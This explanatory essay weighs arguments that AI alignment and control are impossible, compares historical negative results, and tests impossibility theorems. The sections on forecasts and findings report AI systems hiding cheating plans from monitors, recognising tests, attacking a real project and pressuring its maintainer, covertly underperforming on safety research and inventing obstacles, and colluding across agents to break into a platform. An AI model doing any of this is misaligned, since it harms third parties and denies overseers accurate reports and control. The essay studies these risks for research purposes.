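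He has a short proof against explicit control. If someone orders an AI to disobey, it can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction. The proof is valid, but it covers only one self-contradictory order, which nobody needs an AI to follow. His wider conclusion draws on the undecidability theorems and on the burden of proof, since nobody has shown that the control problem can be solved. The lack of such a proof is a reason not to assume success, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

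Remmelt Ellen has presented a different argument, that control is an unsolvable problem, like perpetual motion. It concerns machinery that learns and can maintain and replace its own parts without people. Controlling such machinery requires measuring its effects on the world, modeling and simulating them, comparing them with what is safe, and correcting them. Ellen argues that each step misses some effects and that the gaps compound.

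The next part of the argument is *substrate-needs convergence*. Some components will happen to change their surroundings in ways that produce more components like them, and these will become more common over time, as in natural selection. Machines and people need different conditions. Making chips, for example, involves melting silicon at over 1,400 °C, while human bodies need to be close to room temperature. Ellen concludes that the machinery would gradually make the Earth unfit for people, whatever goals its designers had given it.

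The argument has two conclusions of different strength. One is that nobody can guarantee that the risk stays below a chosen level. The other is that extinction is certain in the long run, which does not follow from the first. It would follow if selection among components always outpaced correction, but that depends on rates. Suppose a machine miscopies one bit in a thousand. If it keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the error rate falls from p to

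$$3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

which is about three in a million, and more copies reduce it further. Errors in the machine's own code therefore need not accumulate. Error correction does not help with side effects on the environment that nobody measures, and these are Ellen's main concern. How fast they would build up is an empirical question, and Ellen's short presentation leaves out the formal reasoning that might settle it.

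### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind debate, answered Yudkowsky point by point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He thinks AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps abruptly, and that no current plan is likely to work without a lot of revision. He also expects companies to be able to sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it.

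Christiano's main objection is that Yudkowsky conflates the claim that the first critical try must succeed with the claim that people cannot learn from failures before then. He accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because people can study small-scale versions of the same problems. On this view, the institutions are a bigger problem than the science, because developers can ignore what they learn.

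He also disputes that alignment methods must work across one huge jump from weak systems to strong ones, because developers can keep training an AI as its abilities gradually increase. He points out that in most fields work is much easier to check than to produce, and he expects AI to speed up alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, so no single act would have to save the world.

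Christiano suggests comparing AI training to animal breeding instead of evolution, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks people bred for friendliness and corrigibility would probably have both traits throughout the current range of human ability, and that the process might keep working far beyond it. Breeding is the closer comparison in that AI developers also choose what to reward. However, the dispute is about AI systems more intelligent than their developers, and no breeder has produced an animal more intelligent than the breeder.

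Christiano's most general criticism is that Yudkowsky often shows that one way of using a tool would fail, then concludes that research on the tool will not help. Future researchers can choose how to use the tool, so a pessimist has to show that no way of using it works. MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is likewise weak evidence that none exists, since very few people had tried. The criticism is sound, but it only lowers confidence in Yudkowsky's conclusion. Christiano says he mostly states his disagreements without arguing for them, and several of them, like Yudkowsky's claims, are forecasts.

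*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (December 2023) traces most of the dispute to disagreements over how fast AI will advance and whether researchers can align systems built with current methods. The two also disagree about what kinds of argument should count.

### The case that AI is easy to control

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope had won a $50,000 prize two months earlier for an essay criticising the "sharp left turn", the idea that AI will suddenly become far more capable and stop sharing human values.

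Belrose and Pope point out that developers can adjust every weight in a neural network, whereas parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside. Developers can also repeat an experiment as often as they like, resetting the AI's memory each time. Belrose and Pope argue that if an AI were secretly planning murder, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights in training) would tend to turn the circuitry behind the plan into something that improved the AI's performance. Pope later added that human values are easy to learn, so an AI should become aligned before it is capable of destroying civilisation.

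In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), Soares answered that having an AI's weights is very different from understanding them. Good behaviour in current systems did not reassure him either. He compared it to squirrels not having invented birth control, which is little evidence of what they would do if they were smarter. He expected any advanced AI to know what people want, but distinguished this from caring about it. He also worried that research explaining how AIs think would probably help people build more powerful AIs before it helped them align any.

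Pope complained that Soares, who had only skimmed the essay, had misread it. The point about weights was about how precisely training can change an AI, and did not require anyone to understand the result. Pope also rejected the comparison with evolution because he thinks the mismatch between human behaviour and reproduction has causes specific to evolution.

Steven Byrnes, a more pessimistic alignment researcher, accepted in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that much of the essay was plausible for AI trained like the language models of the time. But he expected future AI to work more like a brain, and a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain's own learning removing it. Belrose replied that the essay's argument applied to any system whose insides developers could optimise directly, not just to language models. Byrnes also argued that 1 per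 cent was too low even if control was technically easy, because someone would eventually choose to build an AI that pursued its own ends.

The claim about secret plots is weaker than it sounds. Gradient descent changes weights that affect the training score. It puts some pressure against a plan that wastes capacity, but nobody has shown that this pressure is strong enough to remove every such plan. A plan that raises the score may even be reinforced.

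### Forecasts and findings

Soares's remark about squirrels limits what evidence from current systems can show, because evidence helps only where the two sides expected different things. Suppose his view and Pope's both gave a weak AI an 80 per cent chance of behaving well. Both would then give it a 20 per cent chance of misbehaving, and neither outcome would favour either view. Pessimists who give no weight to good behaviour in weak systems therefore cannot give much weight to bad behaviour either.

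A 2025 experiment supported one of Yudkowsky's forecasts. He wrote in 2022 that training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever a monitor detected a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing down its plans. The researchers found this in a harmless experiment and advised developers not to apply such pressure. Christiano had expected this kind of early learning.

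The two sides also disagreed about whether developers could rely on tests. Belrose and Pope thought developers could check an AI's behaviour in realistic simulations by controlling everything it perceives. Soares expected AIs to find ways to distinguish a simulation from a real opportunity. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research supports both sides. Special training reduced the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding information, from 13 to 0.4 per cent in tests. But the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself reduced covert actions.

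The same problem appeared in a more serious case in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Soares had described this gap between knowing and caring.

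The institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. The lower attack rate could be a real improvement, as Christiano, Belrose and Pope would expect when developers learn from a failure, or it could come from better recognition of tests. For example, a model that attacks in 40 per cent of the runs it takes to be real, and never in the others, would attack in 30 per cent of test runs if it recognised a quarter of them as tests. If a later version recognised three quarters, the rate would fall to 10 per cent with no change in what the model would do outside a test.

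OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) bears on Christiano's hope that AI will help with alignment research. OpenAI staff had seen the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as AI capabilities research, but about 10 per cent when it was described as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

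Christiano argued in 2022 that training would remove AIs that hide their abilities, because developers reward impressive work. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, so training did not remove it here. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, though, and not with waiting for a chance to seize power. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. Someone who agrees with Pope can say that the model had absorbed human values, and a pessimist can answer that it acted on them by deceiving its developers. Both descriptions fit the results, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

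In the largest incident of 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July. The evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how the agents debated, pressured one another and chose leaders. Yudkowsky had warned in 2022 against relying on AIs to keep each other in check, though he expected superintelligent AIs to cooperate by reasoning about each other's code. Christiano had replied that this was unlikely to matter for early systems, which would have to judge each other by their behaviour. The agents' use of an ordinary message board fits Christiano's account of how they would cooperate, but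 their successful cooperation weakens the case for plans that depend on AIs checking one another.

METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. That fits a concern of both men, who expect trouble if a very capable AI pursues a reward signal as hard as it can.

Christiano has the better record so far on how useful AI would be before disaster. AI systems have produced important results in mathematics and computer science, including the shortest-routes algorithm that overturned a central conjecture, while people remained in control. Yudkowsky gave no date for the sharp jump in ability he predicted, so it may still come. Christiano does not find the record reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, reports that Christiano warned on a podcast in November 2026 about how fast AI was advancing. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive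 within a year if trends continue.

Given these findings, "easy" is a poor description of controlling AI in 2026. They are also evidence against the idea that the most worrying behaviour would stay hidden until it was too late, since deception and recognition of tests both appeared in systems that people could still study and retrain. Yudkowsky can reply that these are just the early problems and that others will appear later. No evidence yet tests his central forecast about the first critical try, or the 1 per cent estimate.

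### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI acted on its own pessimism. Its founders set it up in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this assumption was wrong. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would pursue goals, and in 2017 it added a programme that involved more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 programme had "largely failed".

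In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He gave two main reasons. MIRI's leaders had lost more of their hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of them had expected. They had also become more hopeful about governments, because politicians and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Senator Chuck Schumer, for example, had opened a forum on AI by asking those present how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Bourgon still considered policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but thought every other plan was even less likely to.

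The change reversed part of Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin*, that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI. He had allowed one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software, and MIRI now works for something close to that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while keeping current, safe uses of AI. MIRI describes alignment research as "a fairly small part" of its activities.

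One MIRI contributor disagreed, arguing in a note to the 2024 update that research remained the organisation's main strength, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. MIRI also dropped its agent foundations team that year. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) first thought this was a serious mistake, but after talking to the team decided that they would do better in an organisation that had hope for their work, and began helping them set one up.

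Another reader predicted that the new strategy would win little political influence and would "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". The prediction about political influence looks doubtful. By autumn 2026, MIRI could cite calls for a possible slowdown from AI company leaders and over a thousand employees, although the year's incidents and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic probably did more to prompt those calls than MIRI did.

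Nobody has measured the effect on researchers. Work on debate and interpretability continued after 2024, so the turn did not stop the field, but some people may never have entered it. *AGI Ruin* gives them little encouragement, since it says that another billion dollars for AI safety research would produce mostly noise. One commenter on Soares's reply to Belrose and Pope wrote that the career decisions of hundreds of people, including the commenter's own, depended on thinking clearly about such arguments. A prediction that researchers will not solve alignment in time becomes more likely to come true if it persuades them to stop trying, whereas Wantzel's proof that ruler and compass cannot trisect every angle holds however many people believe it.

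## Why some negative results stopped work and others guided it

A negative result that is wrong, or narrower than people suppose, can still discourage a line of research for decades, while an entirely correct one can lead to better designs within a few years. The table compares ten cases. "Correction" means the return of serious work or, where work never stopped, the removal of the obstacle.

| Case | Finding | Common conclusion | Control of the money | Rival approach ready? | Correction |
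|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann's proof, 1932 | No hidden variables if averages add in every subgroup | No hidden variables at all | No funder took part | Yes, standard quantum mechanics | 20 years to Bohm's theory, 34 to Bell's diagnosis |
| Palmer's biopsies, 1954 | No bacteria visible with one stain | Bacteria do not live in the stomach | No single funder | Yes, acid treatment | About 30 years; silver stains and a successful culture |
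| ALPAC report, 1966 | Machine translation slower and dearer than freelancers | Machine translation is a dead end | Three US agencies | Yes, human translators | Over 20 years; statistical methods |
| *Perceptrons*, 1969 | Limits on one layer of learned weights | Neural networks cannot work | ARPA had the largest sums | Yes, symbolic AI | 17 years; back-propagation |
| Pierce's letter, 1969 | A judgement, without new evidence | Speech recognition is not worth funding | Bell Laboratories for its own staff, ARPA elsewhere | No | Several years at Bell, about 15 to IBM's 5,000-word system |
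| Lighthill's survey, 1973 | Blind search grows exponentially | Basic AI research has failed | Science Research Council | Only for narrow tasks | About 10 years; knowledge-based programs and Japan's plans |
| Consensus theorem, 1985 | No guaranteed agreement without timing limits or randomness | Change the assumptions | No single funder | Yes, randomness and timing limits | None needed |
| 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses, from 1995 and 2004 | No proof, only failed attempts | Many problems have no much faster algorithm | No single funder | No | About 30 and 20 years; an algorithm found by AI |
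| Obfuscated arguments, 2020 | Debaters could hide errors in long physics arguments | Debate needs new rules | AI companies and institutes | No complete one | Partial solutions from 2023 |
| Sparse autoencoders, 2025 | Linear probes detected harmful requests better | Give the method lower priority | Google DeepMind for its own team | Yes, for detection | None so far; work continues |

Most corrections came from a method that visibly worked, such as back-propagation or a silver stain. Written objections had come much sooner and changed little. Hermann published her objection three years after von Neumann's book, and Block reviewed *Perceptrons* within a year. The Science Research Council printed Michie's and Sutherland's objections in the same volume as Lighthill's survey.

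### Four explanations

Commentary often went further than the result, as with Minsky and Papert's remark about a "sterile" extension, which their theorems came nowhere near proving. Such overstatement need not stop work. Brewer's "two of three" slogan misdescribed the CAP theorem for twelve years, and promoters of new databases cited it in their favour. Work can also stop when the result is reported accurately. ALPAC's technical verdict was accurate for the methods of 1966, yet American funding for machine translation dried up for about twenty years.

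Concentrated funding helps to explain why some negative results stopped work. ALPAC and Lighthill both advised the bodies that paid for the research. Funding explains less about hidden variables, which a physicist could work on with only paper, or about stomach tissue, where no agency had to approve a different stain. Pierce's letter also fits the explanation poorly, because ARPA started a large speech programme two years after it appeared. A dominant funder can also revive a field quickly, as ARPA did for speech recognition in 1986.

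A critic's authority mattered most when people could not check the argument. De Broglie admitted that he had overrated von Neumann's theorem, which some physicists knew only by reputation. In contrast, Minsky and Papert predicted again in 1988 that networks with several layers would disappoint, but researchers kept training them.

The lack of a working alternative fits more of the cases than the other three explanations. Neural network researchers eventually had back-propagation. Designers of distributed systems already had Ben-Or's coin-tossing method when the final version of the consensus theorem came out, so they could keep most of what they wanted.

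The cases of Palmer and von Neumann also count against this explanation. Freedberg and Barron had recommended silver stains fourteen years before Palmer's paper, and Bohm had a working theory from 1952, but for years few people took up either. Acid treatment was healing ulcers and quantum mechanics was predicting experiments correctly, so most doctors and physicists had little need for an alternative. Work can also stop without a satisfactory rival, since Bell Laboratories dropped speech recognition when it had no other method to turn to.

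Ten cases that differ in so many ways cannot separate four explanations. Economists have larger samples, though they cover narrower kinds of bad news.

### Failed drug trials and retracted papers

Drug companies learn of each other's failures within months. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) followed 10,639 projects, each testing one drug for one disease, in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger counted two drugs as the same technology if they acted on the same molecule in the body in the same way. He checked whether companies dropped their own projects in the six months after a competitor dropped one.

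In an average quarter, companies ended about 1.2 per cent of projects. Compared with other projects of the same age for the same disease, the rate was 109 per cent higher after a competitor gave up on the same technology for that disease. It was 17 per cent higher if the competitor had used the same technology against a different disease, and no higher if the competitor had used a different technology against the same disease. Failures in phase II had no detectable effect on whether companies ended projects in phase III, the final stage of trials.

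Similar drugs might simply fail at similar times, which would produce the same pattern. Krieger therefore repeated the analysis with projects too young to have finished their first phase II trial, and the estimates hardly changed.

These companies seem to have considered how far a failure applied to their own work, since they reacted most when the failed project was most like theirs. They also rarely treated a failure as decisive. After the closest kind of failure, the rate at which they ended projects rose by 109 per cent, from 1.2 to about 2.5 per cent a quarter, so they kept roughly 95 projects in 100 through the next six months. Each company had its own money and data, and no single decision could end a whole approach. By Krieger's rough estimate, learning from competitors accounted for 129 of 2,550 terminations and moved more than $2 billion of research spending, though he could not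 tell whether those decisions were wise.

Academic researchers appear to react less selectively. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied the effects of 1,104 retractions of biomedical papers. A retraction removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, so it is not quite a negative result. Using a program that matches papers by subject keywords, they found about 60,000 papers by other people on similar topics, all published before the related retraction. They compared these with about 110,000 papers printed next to them in the same journals.

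After a retraction, citations to related papers fell by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison papers, and the gap kept widening for years. Citations did not fall when the reason for the retraction left the findings intact, as when a publisher had printed an article twice.

Azoulay and colleagues then looked more closely at 589 retracted papers whose findings nobody could rely on. Related papers lost no citations on average if the cause was an honest mistake, but lost 7.8 per cent if it was deliberate deception, even though the retracted finding is equally useless in both cases. Academics cited the related papers less, while company scientists hardly changed their behaviour. The team suspects that academics were partly protecting their reputations by avoiding a tainted field, but accepts that one fraud may also give people reason to distrust related work.

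Funding fell much more than citations did. Compared with similar fields, the fields around those 589 papers produced about 27 per cent fewer new papers and received about 74 per cent less money from the US National Institutes of Health. The two figures overlap, because the team counted only grants that led to papers in the field. Even so, the drop is large for a field that lost one paper.

The best-known example began in 2005, when Woo-Suk Hwang's team in South Korea claimed to have obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. After the claim proved fraudulent, the government cut back stem cell research for five years, and some scientists elsewhere left the field. In late 2007 researchers at Harvard showed that some of the team's lesser claims contained useful clues to other ways of producing such cells.

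### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

The algorithm that Claude found, published in October 2026, disproved two hypotheses that computer scientists had used to argue that dozens of other problems were hard. Both hypotheses concern problems that students learn about early.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the sorted list −8, −3, 1, 2, 7, 12, a program can start with −8 and look for two other numbers that add up to 8. It first tries the smallest and largest of the rest, −3 and 12. Their sum is 9, which is too large, so it replaces 12 with 7. The sum is now 4, which is too small, so it replaces −3 with 1, and 1 + 7 = 8. Each starting number takes at most n such steps, so a list of n numbers takes about n² steps.

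The *all-pairs shortest paths* problem is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network. For a network of n points, the textbook method takes each point in turn and checks whether going through it shortens any of the n² routes. This takes about n³ steps in total.

Under the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, no algorithm solves 3SUM in time n^(2−ε) or all-pairs shortest paths in time n^(3−ε), for any fixed ε greater than zero. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch argued for believing them in a draft from about 2024, which he published in the Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, and he thought the hypotheses were true, but he regretted that they lacked the kind of support that NP-completeness provides.

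Researchers had proved limits for restricted kinds of algorithm. For example, a program that can only add distances and choose the smaller of two needs about n³ operations to find all the shortest paths. That theorem doesn't cover the new algorithm because it also multiplies.

Most of the hypotheses' influence came from *reductions*, which turn one problem into another. 3SUM becomes a geometry problem when each number a is plotted as the point (a, a³). A straight line y = mx + c meets the curve y = x³ where x³ − mx − c = 0, and the three solutions add up to zero because the equation has no x² term. Three different numbers therefore add up to zero exactly when their points lie on a line. For −8, 1 and 7, the slope is 57 from the first point to the second and from the second to the third. A much faster test for three points in a line would give a much faster method for 3SUM, so no such test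 exists if the 3SUM hypothesis is true.

Other reductions led to similar limits for finding the second-shortest route through a network and the block of a table with the largest sum. These two problems also reduce to shortest paths, so the new algorithm speeds them up. Shortest paths reduces to testing for points in a line, but no reduction in the other direction is known. Nobody has a much faster test, though the reason for thinking one impossible no longer holds.

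Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain that 3SUM and shortest paths both reduce to a question about networks with two large groups of points and one small group. The question is which pairs on a given list, each made up of one point from each large group, share a neighbour in the small group. Many researchers had considered a general form of this question one of the most reliably hard problems in the area. Fast matrix multiplication answers this question for every possible pair, listed or not. The new algorithm does the same kind of calculation but skips branches that matter only for unlisted pairs.

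It solves 3SUM in time n^1.9992 and shortest paths in time n^2.9995, which saves factors of n^0.0008 and n^0.0005. Earlier researchers had already sped up 3SUM by powers of log n. Those savings did not refute the hypothesis, because any fixed power of n eventually outgrows every power of log n.

That happens only for very large values of n. For a million numbers, log₂ n is about 20, while n^0.0008 is only 1.011. Going by the exponents alone, the running time would halve only for a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers or a network of about 10⁶⁰² points. The observable universe has around 10⁸⁰ atoms. The algorithm also has constant factors that Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". They expect better exponents, but for now the textbook methods are more practical.

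The hypotheses redirected some work without stopping the search. Kirkpatrick and colleagues describe a decade of research on versions of 3SUM in which a program can prepare the lists in advance. Vassilevska Williams was convinced that a related 2019 conjecture was false and had an idea for refuting it. One of her doctoral students tried the idea with several algebraic identities, but none worked, and the notes lay untouched from March 2023.

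After seeing Claude's proof, which used the same idea, she gave those notes on the failed attempts to two publicly available Claude models, along with a 1982 paper that contained a suitable identity. Each model refuted the conjecture in under half an hour. Without the notes, both failed three times.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the refutation a great success for their field, because reductions built to show that problems were hard now extend one speed-up to many of them. That is generous, since much of the evidence for hardness has disappeared. But researchers had stated the limits as conditional on particular hypotheses, so anyone who wanted a faster algorithm knew which hypothesis to try to refute.

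Gasarch suggests falling back on weaker hypotheses, with exponents of 1.5 for 3SUM and 2.5 for shortest paths, until an AI beats those too. He had reason to be wary, because OpenAI refuted the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* in the same month, as did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). That hypothesis concerns finding on/off settings for n switches that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches, and holds that the time needed grows at least as fast as cⁿ for some c greater than 1.

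### The results that people forget

Historical comparisons like the one in the table have a selection problem. An overread result that a field later corrects makes a good story, so people retell it, while a correct result that prevents wasted work leaves little trace. Suppose that 10 of 100 negative results are wrong. If historians remember eight of the wrong ones and two of the right ones, then 80 per cent of the remembered results are wrong, compared with 10 per cent of all the results.

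The impossibility of perpetual motion is one of the few correct results of this kind that most people have heard of. In 1775 the Académie des Sciences stopped examining machines that supposedly ran forever without fuel, along with attempts to square the circle. It relied largely on past failures, since physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s. Its verdict has held ever since, though nobody knows how many inventors took up other work as a result.

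It also helped engineers. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that an engine could not exceed a certain efficiency, because a better one would make perpetual motion possible. In modern terms, an engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives it off at a lower temperature T₂ can turn at most

$$1 - \frac{T_2}{T_1}$$

of the heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 500 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is 1 − 303/773, or about 61 per cent. An engineer whose turbine reaches 40 per cent knows how much room is left, and that hotter steam would raise the limit.

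Some of the famous negative results may also have saved effort. Hand-written rules never brought fully automatic translation much closer, so American agencies may have avoided years of poor returns by cutting funding after the ALPAC report of 1966. Accounts of the report usually mention the lost research but not this possible saving.

The studies by Krieger and by Azoulay and colleagues largely avoided the selection problem by starting from databases of projects and papers, most of which no historian would mention. But neither study could establish which reactions were mistakes. To estimate how often negative results mislead a field, someone would need a similarly complete list of such results and a judgement, perhaps decades later, on whether each had been right.

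## How to state and test an alignment impossibility argument

Nobody knows how often negative results mislead a field, so people have to judge each new one on its content. The steps below are one way to judge arguments that alignment is impossible.

1. Write out the whole claim, with its quantifiers and its definition of alignment. "Every method fails on some system" is much weaker than "some system defeats every method", and a short summary can fit both.
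2. List the assumptions and, beside each one, name a proposal that drops it. The list shows which plans the argument leaves open.
3. Apply the argument to something that already works, such as verified software or a trusted person. An argument that rules those out too proves too much, so it contains an error or covers less than it seems to.
4. Work out what the argument implies at realistic sizes and error rates. A failure that requires an input longer than all the books ever printed will not trouble anyone.
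5. Try to build a counterexample. Success refutes the claim, as counterexample algorithms did in distributed computing, and a failed attempt can expose an unstated assumption.
6. If the argument is informal, record in advance what would count for it and against it. Otherwise both sides can explain any finding afterwards, as pessimists and optimists about alignment often have.
7. Keep the commentary apart from the result. The commentary has no proof behind it, but people often repeat it more than the result.

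### Mistakes the steps can catch

In 2024 Iris van Rooij and colleagues announced a proof that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. They described the data as pairs of a situation and what a person did in it, and the task as finding a program that predicts the behaviour better than chance. They argued that a fast way to find such programs would also solve a problem that other researchers had shown to be intractable.

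In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) applied the proof to a task that neural networks can already do. The mathematics stays the same if each pair is a photograph and its correct label. The proof would then show that computers cannot learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, but neural networks learned to do this in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones.

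The mistake was in the quantifiers. The proof allows the data to follow any pattern a computer can generate quickly, and some of those patterns, such as the output of a good cipher, are too hard to learn. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of them, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that it is learnable.

A theorem about *hallucinations*, false statements by language models, shows why error rates matter. Ziwei Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for some set of correct answers, any language model hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. A journalist cited this as a reason why hallucinations "can't be stopped". In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025), Suzuki, He and colleagues proved a stronger version, but also proved that enough good training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as anyone likes.

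Both results hold because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose half of the questions users ask are one word long, a quarter are two words, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question longer than 20 words is wrong about infinitely many questions, but only about one in a million of the questions users ask is that long.

The reassuring results need the same check. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, so a model might have to see nearly every question users are likely to ask, which could take an impossibly large amount of data. A low average failure rate also offers little protection against someone who deliberately searches for questions on which the model fails.

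Commentary on a theorem can mislead readers about what it proves. Gumbau Mezquita summarises his theorem about self-modifying AI as "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever", but he counts a system as narrow if its behaviour has stopped changing. A model with the knowledge of every human expert would apparently qualify once its developers had frozen its weights. Most readers would take "narrow" to mean that a system can do only a few tasks, and nobody has proved the claim in that sense.

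### Evidence about systems that nobody has built

Scientists normally test predictions by observation, and engineers improve a design by trying it and seeing how it fails. Neither can do this directly with AI far more capable than any that exists. Researchers can study current models and toy problems, but they need a separate argument that the findings will carry over to such AI. They also borrow methods from theoretical computer science, where people have long reasoned about things they cannot observe, such as all possible programs.

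One method is to prove that even an easy version of a problem is impossible, so harder versions must be too. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson did this with their weak definition of consensus. In alignment, the method appears in arguments about *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop reflecting a goal once people optimise for the measure. Some critics object that people's wishes keep changing, so there is no fixed goal for the measure to depart from. Defenders answer that a fixed goal is the easier case, so a difficulty there should also apply to a moving goal. They assume that a moving goal is harder, which is open to dispute.

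Other results rule out an argument without ruling out its conclusion. Complexity theorists have proved that three techniques cannot, by themselves, settle whether P equals NP. Anyone with a new proof can check whether it relies on one of them. Similarly, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, blocks the argument that a very intelligent AI would be benevolent simply because it was intelligent, but it doesn't show that such an AI would be dangerous.

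Claims about "most" cases need care. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems, takes exponential time on its worst inputs but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by proving that small random changes to an input make the expected time short. Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain simplified environments, most possible goals give an AI a reason to seek power. But developers do not pick goals at random, so the danger also depends on which goals training tends to produce.

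Informal arguments about whether alignment is possible are easier to test if both sides write down probabilities first. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance that next year's models will hide mistakes more often than this year's at 60 per cent, and an optimist puts it at 20 per cent. If the models do hide mistakes more often, the odds in favour of the pessimist's view should triple. If they don't, the odds should halve, because the pessimist gave that outcome a 40 per cent chance and the optimist gave it 80 per cent.

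### Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem

The whole procedure can be tried on a theorem that two computer scientists, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved about systems that receive a question and either answer it or reply "don't know". They use three definitions:

- **Safety:** the system never gives a false answer.
- **Trust:** people assume that the system is safe.
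- **AGI:** whenever a person can prove the correct answer to a question, the system has some chance of giving that answer too.

The theorem is that a safe and trusted system cannot be an AGI.

The proof uses questions about whether a program always stops. For any system A, a programmer can write a program G that asks A whether G always stops. If A answers "yes", G runs forever. If A gives any other reply, G stops at once. "Yes" would therefore be a false answer, so a safe A never gives it, and G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G stops, but A can never say so.

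This short version assumes that A always replies and makes no random choices. The full proof avoids both assumptions by having the program check a finished record of one of A's runs, a check that always finishes. Panigrahy and Sharan also extend the result to planning by treating each step of a program as a move in a puzzle and asking whether any series of moves reaches the goal.

G is similar to the program that Turing used for the halting problem. Panigrahy and Sharan add trust, which gives people a premise for proving the answer that A cannot give. John Lucas and Roger Penrose had argued from a related theorem of Kurt Gödel's that people can recognise truths that no machine can prove. Critics replied that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid that dispute because their theorem needs only an assumption about the machine.

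### Testing the theorem

The claim is that for every safe and trusted system, there is some question that people can answer and the system cannot. The question is different for each system. Developers could train a new system to answer the question that the old one could not, but, as Panigrahy and Sharan point out, there would then be another question that the new system could not answer.

The theorem's definition of safety is about giving correct answers reliably and has little to do with harm. Under this definition, a system that gave correct instructions for making nerve gas would be safe, and a single mistake in arithmetic would make a system unsafe. The theorem therefore has no direct bearing on whether an AI acts as people intend.

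For each of the theorem's main assumptions, there is a proposal that drops it. The theorem requires an AGI to match people on every question they can settle. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead describes techniques for limiting how autonomous, general or intelligent a system is. Its example is a self-driving car that drives better than any human but poses a negligible risk of escaping control because it can do little else. The theorem also requires the AGI never to give a false answer, whereas many users would accept a low error rate.

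A less obvious assumption is that a proof may take A's safety as a premise. If people trust A only because it has passed many tests, their proof that G stops is no more certain than those tests, and a mathematician who rejected the premise might have no proof.

People can also set a weaker requirement. A hospital that wants reliable software, for example, doesn't need a system that can answer every question about itself.

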